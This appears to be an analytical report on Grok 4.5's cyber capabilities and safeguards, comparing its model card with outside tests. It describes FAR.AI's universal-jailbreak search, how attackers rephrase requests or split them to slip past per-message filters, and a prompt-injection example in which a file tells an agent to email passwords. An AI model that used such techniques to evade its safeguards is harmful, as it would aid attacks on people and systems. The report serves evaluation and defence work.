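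To test end-to-end attacks, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent must break into one machine after another. OpenAI had the UK's AI Security Institute do this for GPT-5.5 before release. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, OpenAI reports, and failed on a simulated industrial control system. For the next generation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* says that the models could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. SpaceXAI's sentence about defenders sounds similar, but the Grok 4.5 card has no range test behind it. (Its HackerBench tasks do involve chains of steps, but SpaceXAI used them to measure refusals.)

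Even results on all of these tests would not settle whether defenders or attackers benefit more, because that also depends on how quickly people update their software and who has access to the model. SpaceXAI's claim is plausible for a careful maintainer with a good update system, but as a general statement about Grok 4.5, it is an opinion.

### Tests by outsiders

XBOW, which sells automated security testing, published the first outside result the day after the launch, five days before the model card. *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle of the AI Security Market* reports that Grok 4.5 eventually solved about 93% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's own benchmark, slightly more than Mythos and GPT-5.5 at the same number of steps. GPT-5.5 reached a slightly higher maximum when XBOW gave it a larger budget.

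XBOW was more interested in the cost. On a budget of about $1, Grok 4.5 solved roughly 75% of the vulnerabilities, against about 65% for the nearest alternatives. It used about as many tokens as GPT-5.5, so XBOW attributed most of the advantage to SpaceXAI's pricing. This is useful evidence that lower prices can make more attacks succeed on a fixed budget, though XBOW doesn't describe the benchmark's tasks or say how many there are.

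Vals AI's CyberBench provides the best independent evidence on finding and fixing flaws. It has 60 tasks in which the agent must find and trigger a flaw without a description of it, and 56 in which the agent must write a patch. The flaws are newer than CyberGym's, the agents have no internet access, and every model uses the same agent software. As of 5 November 2026, Grok 4.5 scored 71.01% overall, ranking 21st of 48 entries. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.31%, and the leader, a model listed as "Wonder", scored 80.36%.

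Grok 4.5's exact rank means little, because the standard error with 116 tasks is about four points, which spans roughly ninth to thirtieth place, and because refusals lower the rank of some strong models. Still, scoring 71% on tasks like these shows that Grok 4.5 is skilled at the work SpaceXAI says defenders will want, and that its safeguards allowed most of it. However, it no longer had a price advantage. Grok 4.5 cost $2.95 per test, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which XBOW had not included in its comparison, scored 73.63% for $0.40.

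Neither the British nor the American government's AI testing institute appears to have published an evaluation of Grok 4.5. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what such an evaluation could have added. The institutes tested Kimi K3 on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, and it never managed to run its own code (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

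Kimi K3 scores 75.24% on CyberBench, four points more than Grok 4.5 and one point less than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can evidently be good at crashing and patching programs and still fail to take control of one. Grok 4.5's scores on CyberGym and CyberBench therefore don't show whether it can do so.

In an informal trial, Mohan Pedhapati, chief technical officer of the security firm Hacktron, asked Grok 4.5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6 Sol to build a complete exploit for a recent version of Chrome, starting from flaws that Google had already fixed. *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that Grok 4.5 got partway and then stalled, so Pedhapati ended the run. GPT-5.6 Sol in its Ultra configuration finished the exploit in three days, using about $1,600 in tokens.

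This result fits SpaceXAI's suggestion that Grok 4.5 falls short of full attacks, but it comes from a single run with very unequal budgets. Sol Ultra used 2.1 billion tokens and handed much of the work to 74 sub-agents, while Grok 4.5 had used 458 million tokens when Pedhapati stopped it. GPT-5.6 Sol in its Medium configuration used about as many tokens as Grok 4.5 and got stuck at the same stage.

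## The refusal test and the safeguards SpaceXAI described

In SpaceXAI's testing, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on CyberGym with safeguards off, but customers use the model with safeguards on. SpaceXAI tested the safeguarded model on HackerBench, an internal set of hacking tasks, some of which a model should refuse. Grok 4.5 carried out 7.8% of the requests it should have refused and refused none of the benign ones. These results depend on which safeguards were running, and SpaceXAI describes its safeguards only briefly.

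### Refusal training, system prompts and filters

SpaceXAI writes that refusals come from several layers of safeguards. Refusal training is the layer inside the model. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on example replies and then with reinforcement learning, using human feedback, automatic checks and grades from other models. It wanted the model to refuse requests showing "clear intent to cause severe harm or engage in criminal activity". xAI's framework on severe risks has a similar rule, called the "basic refusal policy".

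The requirement of clear intent is hard to meet for security requests. A dual-use request like the one about the badge printer doesn't show whether the user means harm, so a model that followed the rule exactly would help. An attacker can often avoid triggering the rule by leaving out the reason for asking.

SpaceXAI also gives Grok 4.5 standing instructions, called system prompts, that steer it toward honesty and away from refusing "benign or hypothetical discussions". They place special emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but SpaceXAI mentions no such instruction about hacking. As described, the prompts therefore mainly encourage Grok 4.5 to answer security requests. Businesses that use the API normally write their own system prompts, and SpaceXAI doesn't say whether its instructions still apply when they do.

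Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters outside the model that check for child sexual abuse material, self-harm, and biological and chemical weapons, "alongside cyber-specific input safety controls". SpaceXAI says it never silently switches a user to a weaker model, so a blocked request presumably ends in a refusal.

The cyber controls seem to have been new with Grok 4.5. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as examples of what its filters rejected. In April 2026, xAI mentioned a filter for Grok 4.20 only in connection with chemical and biological knowledge, having concluded that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk. The "new safeguards" Cursor mentioned on launch day may well be the cyber controls.

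Filtering inputs is harder when the model works as an agent. In a chat, the harmful part of a request is usually in the user's message. A coding agent gets most of its information from files and the output of commands it runs, so the user may only write "get this script working" when the script attacks a payroll server. SpaceXAI doesn't say whether the cyber controls inspect files and command output, and it doesn't describe any filter that checks what the model writes.

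### Which products had the filters

In the first version of the card, SpaceXAI named one of these filters, a "cyber/bio-relevant input decider", in a passage about BixBench, a computational biology test. It wrote that the filter applied in Grok Build and in other products that give the model tools. Together with the refusal policies and Grok Build's rules on tool use, the filter was supposed to make the model refuse "clear dual-use or weapons-path requests". SpaceXAI did not explain the filter, but its name suggests a classifier that decides whether a message may reach the model.

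The 20 July revision dropped the passage, which contained the only statement that a particular product had a cyber filter. SpaceXAI probably didn't remove the filter itself, since the revised card still mentions cyber-specific input controls and reports the same HackerBench results.

"May be augmented" could mean that the filters run in some products, for some customers, or that SpaceXAI can switch them on at will. The next card supports the first reading. It says Grok 4.6 has the additional filters "on some deployment surfaces", meaning some of the products and services that offer the model. If Grok 4.5 worked the same way, some customers were using it without the filters.

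SpaceXAI doesn't say which customers, and an attacker would pick whichever product had the weakest protection. OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks* at least tells customers that its API and its coding agent, Codex, have different safeguards, and that OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity.

Cursor's role is also unclear because its launch post didn't say where the new safeguards ran. Cursor's help page *Cyber Safeguards* covers only Anthropic's restrictions on its Opus models and doesn't mention Grok. It attributes the blocks users encounter on those models to Anthropic's API, not to Cursor.

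The longer remarks that Sina attributed to Cursor mention identifying and blocking malicious users. That would require monitoring accounts over time, which neither version of the Grok 4.5 card describes. Such monitoring can catch an attacker who splits a job into a dozen harmless-looking questions to get past a filter that reads one message at a time. In September, SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) described monitoring sessions and users after release, but the post is about Grok 4.6 and biology, so it doesn't establish that Grok 4.5 had such monitoring in July.

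The CyberGym result makes the location of the filters more important. A company can turn off a filter or delete an instruction in a moment, but refusal training changes the model itself. SpaceXAI doesn't explain how it removed the safeguards for CyberGym. If it ran the released model and only took away the filters and prompts, then refusal training did little to stop the model from crashing programs, and a product without filters would offer much the same ability. If it used a separate version that had never had refusal training, the result tells us nothing about products without filters. (Reproducing a known flaw is dual-use work, so SpaceXAI may never have trained the model to refuse it.)

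### What HackerBench contains

HackerBench is modelled on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its tasks require several skills in sequence, such as identifying the software a target runs, finding a weakness, and exploiting it.

In the card of 14 July, SpaceXAI called HackerBench an "offensive, CTF-style suite of hacker tasks" and scored it by "harmful compliance" and false-positive refusals. This was confusing because capture-the-flag puzzles are legal exercises that a model has no obvious reason to refuse. In the revision, SpaceXAI explained that the suite also contains benign tasks and "harmful-intent, borderline, and dual-use requests that should be refused", and renamed the main measure "harmful/dual-use compliance".

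SpaceXAI almost certainly relabelled existing results, because the percentages and the version number, 0.2, stayed the same. The new label shows that 7.8% is an average over harmful, borderline and dual-use requests, and SpaceXAI doesn't give separate rates. From the label on 14 July, a reader would have taken it as the share of harmful requests that Grok 4.5 carried out.

A score of 7.8% could come from a safe model or a dangerous one. Suppose half the requests were plainly harmful and half were dual-use. Grok 4.5 would score 7.8% if it refused every harmful request and carried out 15.6% of the dual-use ones, which would make it safe and fairly strict with defenders. It would get the same score if it carried out 15.6% of the harmful requests and refused every dual-use one, which would make it dangerous and useless to defenders. SpaceXAI writes that the model refuses "the large majority of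 clearly harmful cyber requests", but that would be true in both cases.

The revised description is also hard to reconcile with SpaceXAI's statement that it does not restrict any legitimate use, since defenders send dual-use requests too. Perhaps the requests labeled dual-use in HackerBench are much more useful for attack than for defense. A few examples would settle this, but neither version of the card includes any.

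### The results

SpaceXAI tested each rival with the safeguards its developer normally supplies. The Grok 4.6 card repeats the July results and adds two models.

| Model | Harmful or dual-use requests carried out | Benign requests refused | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% | August |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% | July |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% | July |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% | July |
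| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% | August |

Grok 4.5 carried out about a third as many of these requests as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. This is the best result for Grok 4.5's safeguards in the July card, but SpaceXAI had an advantage because it wrote the tasks, decided which ones a model should refuse, and trained Grok 4.5 on its own refusal policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have different policies, so their models may have answered some requests that those companies want them to answer. The test can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate reflects weak safeguards or a deliberate choice to help more defenders.

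Grok 4.5's benign refusal rate of 0.0% is not very impressive, since four of the five models scored the same. One of them, Opus 4.8, would not reproduce any of the known vulnerabilities when SpaceXAI ran CyberGym for the first card, yet it refused none of HackerBench's benign tasks. Unless the two set-ups differed importantly, those benign tasks must be much milder than reproducing a published flaw. A maintainer can therefore learn little from Grok 4.5's score about whether the model will help crash the badge printer.

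In a September discussion of biology, SpaceXAI judged the risk from wrongly refusing legitimate work to be "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". A company with this view needs benign tasks hard enough to reveal wrongful refusals, but HackerBench revealed none in most of these models.

The results could also depend heavily on how SpaceXAI graded the answers. An agent might scan a target, find a weak login page and then refuse to break in, or it might try to break in and fail. SpaceXAI doesn't say whether either would count as compliance, or whether people, a program or another model did the grading. If only successful attacks counted, failed attempts would be grouped with refusals, and the 7.8% would understate how often Grok 4.5 tried.

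SpaceXAI also leaves out the number of tasks and any margin of error. The published percentages give a hint about the size. If every model received the same requests once, no set of fewer than 180 could produce 7.8%, 22.8% and 25.0% after rounding. With exactly 180, Grok 4.5 would have carried out 14, and the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. The 15-point gap between Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 would be about four times its own standard error, so it would be very unlikely to come from chance. The difference of 0.9 points between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 could easily come from chance. (A smaller set that SpaceXAI ran several times could also produce these percentages, with more uncertainty.)

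SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.6 card on 17 August, five days after publishing it. It listed corrected HackerBench results among the changes but did not say which numbers had been wrong, which is another reason for caution. Grok 4.5's results in the corrected card match its July results.

### What 7.8% would mean for an attacker

If attackers sent 10,000 requests like the ones in HackerBench that Grok 4.5 should refuse, the model would carry out about 780 of them. Not all would lead to successful attacks, because some answers would be wrong and some targets would be well protected. Real attackers' requests may also be easier or harder to recognise than SpaceXAI's.

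If each attempt has a 7.8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.922¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, even though the model would refuse more than nine requests in ten.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong for repeated attempts at the same request. The 7.8% is an average over many requests. If Grok 4.5 always refused 90% of them and carried out the other 10% on 78% of attempts, the average would still be 7.8%, but ten tries at a randomly chosen request would produce at least one success only about 10% of the time.

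An attacker can also do better than 56%, because people learn from refusals and the fifth wording may be much more likely to work than the first. The attacker can also try another way to reach the same goal. Blocking accounts after repeated refusals would help against this, which is one reason it matters whether SpaceXAI or Cursor was doing so in July.

### Why the jailbreak rate is lower

SpaceXAI also published compliance rates for other kinds of harmful requests, all much lower than 7.8%. The model complied with 1.1% of general harmful requests and, under jailbreak attack, with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused. The rates come from different sets of requests, so the lower rate under attack doesn't show that jailbreaks make the model safer.

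For the general test, SpaceXAI collected harmful requests across its main policy categories, with intentions "ranging from clear to well-hidden", and translated them into six languages. A separate model graded the replies. The requests resemble those people send to consumer chatbots, although Grok 4.5 was not yet available in the consumer apps. SpaceXAI says the results also apply to Grok Build.

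A low rate of compliance with harmful requests in chat may not carry over to agentic work. xAI reported in its Grok 4.20 card that, to the nearest percent, the model complied with 0% of harmful chat requests but 30% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a public test that gives an agent malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. The AgentHarm result did not involve a jailbreak. SpaceXAI did not report AgentHarm for Grok 4.5. The closest test in the July card is probably HackerBench, which uses chains of steps, and the compliance rate there was much higher than on either the general test or the jailbreak test.

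SpaceXAI's jailbreak test used a regularly updated collection of attacks, some in a single message and some spread over a conversation, placed in either the user's message or the system message. SpaceXAI did not say how many of the requests concerned hacking. If most concerned things like nerve agents, which the model is strongly trained to refuse, the average would stay low even with a fairly effective jailbreak. For example, a jailbreak that doubled compliance everywhere could raise the compliance rate from 0.365% to 0.73% on one set of requests and from 7.8% to 15.6% on HackerBench. The published figures are consistent with both that outcome and jailbreaks having no effect on cyber requests.

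Running HackerBench's harmful requests with and without jailbreaks would show directly whether jailbreaks make Grok 4.5 answer requests it would otherwise refuse. xAI's Grok 4.20 card reports a similar test on general requests, in which compliance rose from 0.00 to 0.01 when the jailbreak was in the user's message. SpaceXAI published no such comparison for Grok 4.5.

Jailbreak rates also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. The Grok 4.6 card reports a 1.5% jailbreak rate for Grok 4.5 on StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests, which is twice its rate on SpaceXAI's own collection. Grok 4.6 did far better than Grok 4.5 on SpaceXAI's collection, at 0.04%, but worse on StrongREJECT, at 3.9%. A developer that reported results only from its own collection would have shown a large improvement and missed the decline. Outside testers can choose attacks that the developer hasn't prepared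 for. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* contrasts Grok 4.5 with two rivals whose defences held.

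## Independent tests of Grok 4.5's safeguards

Within hours of Grok 4.5's release on 8 July, a tester publicly claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. The security vendor Penligent pointed out that a few screenshots don't show how many attempts failed or whether anyone could repeat the result.

The following week, FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, systematically tested 1,500 jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and found more than 400 that worked reliably in at least one area of serious harm. None of the same attacks worked reliably on the flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceXAI published its model card the same week, reporting that Grok 4.5 carried out 0.73% of forbidden requests under jailbreak attack. The two results are not directly comparable, because FAR.AI counted the jailbreaks that worked reliably, while SpaceXAI measured the share of forbidden requests that the model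 carried out.

### How FAR.AI ran the test

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared Grok 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study used each developer's API, so it tested any filters running there as well as the model's refusal training. Grok 4.5 ran at its highest reasoning setting, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

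The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The cyber requests cover subjects such as malware, network intrusion and data theft. In each domain, half the requests are openly malicious. The other half don't state a purpose but ask for technical details with little or no legitimate use. Two outside experts reviewed each request in this second group.

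This avoids HackerBench's problem of mixing harmful requests with dual-use ones. The FAR.AI team also asked each model whether a responsible assistant should refuse the requests. Grok 4.5 either rated each of the 72 cyber requests as harmful or declined to rate it, which the team counted as a harmful rating. It is therefore hard to attribute the model's later failures to a more permissive policy.

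The attacks combined 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. The team assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500. The attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to a model's replies.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested attacks in three rounds, separately for each model and domain. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least 12 of another 24. Attacks that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, and those that succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 requests, counted as universal jailbreaks. The first round should have eliminated few effective attacks, since one that works 75% of the time would pass it about 97% of the time.

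An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. To check the grader, FAR.AI's testers labelled 600 answers by hand, then reviewed the answers where their labels and the grader's differed, without seeing either verdict. The grader agreed with the final labels on 89.0% of the answers.

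Most of its errors made the models look safer than they were. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. On cyber requests, it missed five of 44 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged none of the 92 other answers. The sample included answers from Grok 4.3 but not Grok 4.5, so the error rates may differ somewhat for Grok 4.5.

### Hundreds of universal jailbreaks

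| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Each jailbreak in the table was universal in at least one of the five domains. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks met that standard. Someone trying the random attacks would have about an even chance of finding a universal one within 11 attempts, and a 95% chance within 46.

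FAR.AI measures robustness mainly by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini, this is the amount spent on API calls divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The result was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini, which implies that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini. Cheaper queries explain a small part of the gap, and the rest comes from Grok 4.5 having three and a half times as many universal jailbreaks.

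In the cyber domain, the average cost for Grok 4.5 was $24, the lowest of any domain. However, this average counts minor variations on one idea as separate discoveries. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who needs just one jailbreak, discounting near-duplicates and adding the expense of confirming that the jailbreak is reliable. By this measure, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 had universal jailbreaks, at $206, and the chemical weapons domain was the cheapest, at $102. Cyber is therefore Grok 4.5's weakest domain only by the first measure.

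The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the second method. If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks would be. The team used this limit to calculate the least an attacker would probably have to spend. The fair comparison in cyber is therefore $206 against at least $14,200, a ratio of about 69. The ratio of $14,000 to $24 is nearly 600, but those figures come from different calculations.

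FAR.AI also overstated one result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its 29 July announcement. It wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". The $58 attack was universal in at least one domain, but no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

### What happened without a jailbreak

As a baseline, the team sent each request ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered three of the 72 cyber requests at least once, and all three were technical requests with no stated purpose. It never answered an openly malicious one. These results support SpaceXAI's statement that the model refuses most clearly harmful cyber requests. They also suggest that the 7.8% compliance rate on HackerBench came largely from borderline and dual-use requests, although HackerBench tasks take several steps and may be harder for a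 model to judge.

Jailbreaks removed most of the protection against openly malicious requests. Models under attack answered them almost as readily as requests with no stated purpose, according to the show notes for *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview in which FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave discussed the results. This is a weakness in refusal rules that depend on clear intent, such as SpaceXAI's.

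In the baseline, the team also recorded how often each API blocked a request before the model could answer. These rates provide evidence of which products had SpaceXAI's cyber filters.

| Model | Biology requests blocked | Cyber requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81–100% | 81–94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–100% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81–83% | 0% |

(Where there are two figures, the first is for technical requests and the second for openly malicious ones.)

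The team recorded no blocks by SpaceXAI's cyber input controls on these requests. The simplest explanation is that the controls were not running on the ordinary API that week. Alternatively, they may have been running but too narrow to catch these requests, or they may have returned normal-looking refusals, which the team would have counted as the model's own. The last explanation is less likely, because Grok 4.5's biology blocks appeared as blocks in the API.

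Biology was the only domain in which neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak, and both APIs blocked the most requests there. This suggests the filters helped, but blocking at the API isn't the only possible defence. GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked less than 3% of the chemical requests, and the model still had no universal jailbreaks in that domain.

Gleave thinks developers protected biology better because they started there and because the line between harmful and legitimate questions is clearer. A developer can also block a wide range of biology questions without losing much business. Broad blocking is harder in cyber because malicious code can closely resemble ordinary system software and coding agents bring in much of the revenue. These difficulties would apply strongly to a programming model like Grok 4.5. But Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding agents, and their APIs blocked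 most or all of the harmful cyber requests.

Those stricter filters may also interfere with legitimate requests, but the leaderboard doesn't measure this because FAR.AI sent none. Gleave gave an example from biology in which Fable 5 treated a question about how sake is fermented as sensitive and switched the conversation to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that tests whether models refuse harmful requests, including under attack, while still answering harmless ones.

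### Little sign of progress in cyber since Grok 4.3

The team had tested Grok 4.3 with the same attacks two weeks earlier. In biology, ten of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none did against Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI had improved its protection in that domain. In the other four domains, including cyber, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

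The API tests therefore show no sign of improvement from the new safeguards that Cursor mentioned at launch. Those safeguards may have been working inside Cursor's editor, which FAR.AI did not test.

### How a low average can hide reliable attacks

SpaceXAI's 0.73% is an average over many attacks and requests, while FAR.AI counted the attacks that work reliably. An average can be low even when some attacks almost always succeed, if the others usually fail.

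In FAR.AI's random search, for example, each of the 63 universal jailbreaks succeeds on at least 54 requests in one domain. Suppose the team had run all 1,000 random attacks on all 360 requests, each universal jailbreak had succeeded exactly 54 times, and no other attempts had succeeded. There would be 63 × 54 = 3,402 successes in 360,000 attempts, an average success rate of about 0.9%.

This is the lowest average consistent with 63 universal jailbreaks. The true average is higher if any of the 63 worked in other domains, or if any of the other 937 attacks ever succeeded. Still, the average can be below 1% even when dozens of attacks each defeat the safeguards in a whole domain.

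By the same calculation, if SpaceXAI's test had the same layout as FAR.AI's, its average of 0.73% would be consistent with as many as 48 universal jailbreaks in every 1,000 attacks, or with none if every attack worked on less than 1% of requests. SpaceXAI would need to publish its results for each attack to show how many there were.

The tests must still have differed in other ways, because even the minimum for FAR.AI's random attacks is slightly above SpaceXAI's 0.73%. For the expert's attacks, with 385 universal jailbreaks out of 500, the average would be at least 385 × 54 / 180,000, or about 11.6%, nearly 16 times SpaceXAI's figure. SpaceXAI may have used weaker attacks, trained Grok 4.5 to resist the ones in its collection, chosen requests that the model refuses more firmly, or tested with filters that were missing from the API.

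The average also matters less to an attacker who can find the best method and reuse it. If someone planning an intrusion had ten questions that Grok 4.5 should refuse, the model would answer an average of 0.07 of them at the average success rate of 0.73%, but seven or eight with a universal cyber jailbreak.

Even a low success rate also produces many successful attacks when many people try. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models in red-teaming contests, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded.

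### What the test leaves out

The team scored text answers from ordinary API conversations. It did not give Grok 4.5 tools or ask it to break into a system, so the results don't show whether a jailbroken Grok 4.5 would carry out an attack as an agent. Grok 4.20's AgentHarm result showed that a model's resistance in chat doesn't reliably predict its behavior as an agent.

The grader checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. This matters because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. In the interview, Gleave cited an ETH Zurich experiment in which accuracy on maths questions fell by up to 92% when researchers jailbroke models trained to refuse such questions. More recent work from Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. FAR.AI could not check whether jailbreaking made Grok 4.5 less capable, because it had no version without safeguards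 for comparison. SpaceXAI could run that comparison, since it measured Grok 4.5's CyberGym score with the safeguards off.

The dollar figures include the price of API calls but not the work of building FAR.AI's tools, or of opening new accounts if SpaceXAI blocks the old ones. A beginner would probably have to spend more than $58 or put in extra time. An expert might spend less, because most of the hand-designed attacks worked.

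FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be stronger. It describes the test as a minimum standard, so the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't prove that those models are secure. This limitation matters less for the Grok 4.5 results, since stronger attacks could only have found more jailbreaks.

### Reactions and later results

A second outside ranking has the same strongest and weakest models as FAR.AI's. F5 (2026), a company that sells security products, added 16 models to its security index in August. Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

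FAR.AI gave the developers an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. SpaceXAI does not appear to have responded publicly. Gleave said that developers react very differently to such reports, with one treating a serious universal jailbreak as a top priority and another replying that fixing it was "not on our roadmap". Gleave did not name either company.

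FAR.AI planned to update the leaderboard as new models came out. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 two weeks after the announcement, and the July results cannot show whether the company fixed the weaknesses in it.

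## How the disclosures compare with other Grok models and with rivals

With Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI replaced the cyber tests it had used for earlier models and stopped stating how much risk the model's hacking ability posed. It restored part of this a month later in the Grok 4.6 card. By 9 July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published much more detailed cyber sections, including findings that reflected badly on their own safeguards. Both companies also restricted some cyber abilities to vetted users, while SpaceXAI presented the absence of such limits as a selling point.

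### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, and its representatives did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a system card existed. The date on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is 20 August. That is the date of the last update, so an earlier version may have come out first.

For this card, xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards and ran two cyber tests. Without hints, the model solved 43% of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges in CyBench (a different test from Vals AI's CyberBench). It also correctly answered 79% of the cyber questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. xAI reported that unnamed outside testers had found the model weaker than a human professional at end-to-end attacks. xAI therefore judged its refusal policy sufficient for cyber and added no cyber filter, although it did filter requests about biological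 and chemical weapons.

The earlier evidence was thin, but the reasoning made it clear that the safeguards would need to change once a Grok model matched a professional. The refusal policy listed hacking among the activities to decline and put extra emphasis on cyber weapons, as well as on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. SpaceXAI dropped cyber weapons from that emphasis in the Grok 4.5 card.

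xAI dated the Grok 4.20 card 7 April 2026, when the model was already available in its consumer apps. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of CyBench and answered 91% of the WMDP cyber questions. Because the CyBench result did not exceed the "current frontier", xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk.

This was a weaker argument than the one for Grok 4, because a model can trail the best ones and still be dangerous if they are dangerous. A month earlier, OpenAI had released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). xAI's conclusion may still have been right, since Grok 4.20's CyBench score of 53% probably put it well behind Anthropic's strongest models. By June, CyBench had become too easy to show differences between those models, so Anthropic no longer ran it, according to the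 company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Some of Grok 4.20's other results were worse than its predecessor's. On AgentHarm, a public test of malicious agent tasks, the share of tasks it carried out rose from 14% to 30%. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2% to 33%. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a file in the badge printer's code might tell any AI agent that opens it to email the company's passwords to a stranger. Test conditions may have differed between the two cards, so the size of these increases is uncertain.

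xAI also ran an automated audit in which another system tried to draw Grok into misbehaving. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, up from 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI called this a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts better.

### Tests missing from the Grok 4.5 card

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
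| CyBench: challenges solved | 43% | 53% | not reported | not reported |
| WMDP: cyber questions answered correctly | 79% | 91% | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| CVE-Bench: score for exploiting web applications | not reported | not reported | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| SecureCodeReview: score for repairing code | not reported | not reported | 49.4% | 58.7% |
| AgentHarm: malicious tasks carried out | 14% | 30% | not reported | not reported |
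| AgentDojo: successful prompt injections | 2% | 33% | not reported | not reported |

SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.5 figures in this table only in August, in the Grok 4.6 card. The July card for Grok 4.5 included CyberGym and HackerBench results instead. It shared no cyber test with the Grok 4.20 card, so a customer moving from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.5 could not tell how much the hacking ability had grown. CyberGym was a reasonable replacement for CyBench, but SpaceXAI could have run both once to make the two sets of results comparable.

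Dropping AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test, matters more because Grok 4.5 is a coding model, and coding agents constantly read files and web pages written by strangers. Its predecessor had let a third of the test's attacks through. SpaceXAI reported no prompt-injection test for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6. Its jailbreak test placed attacks in the user's message or the system message, whereas a prompt injection comes from someone who is neither the user nor the business running the agent. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910 out of 1 for resisting known attacks through search results and function calls. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan.

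SpaceXAI also dropped the misuse audit, a sabotage audit and a test of manipulating others. It kept tests of honesty under pressure, flattery, refusals, jailbreaks, and biological and chemical knowledge. xAI had given unnamed outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to probe its refusals and look for deception, though it published none of their results. For Grok 4.5, outside companies ran some of the coding and office benchmarks, but SpaceXAI mentions no outside test of cyber ability or safeguards.

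SpaceXAI's two earlier arguments for low cyber risk would not have worked well for Grok 4.5. The model was close to the leaders on CyberGym, so the company could not argue that it was far behind, and the company published no comparison with human professionals. SpaceXAI described the capability as "enhanced" and most useful to defenders, but did not say whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

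### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

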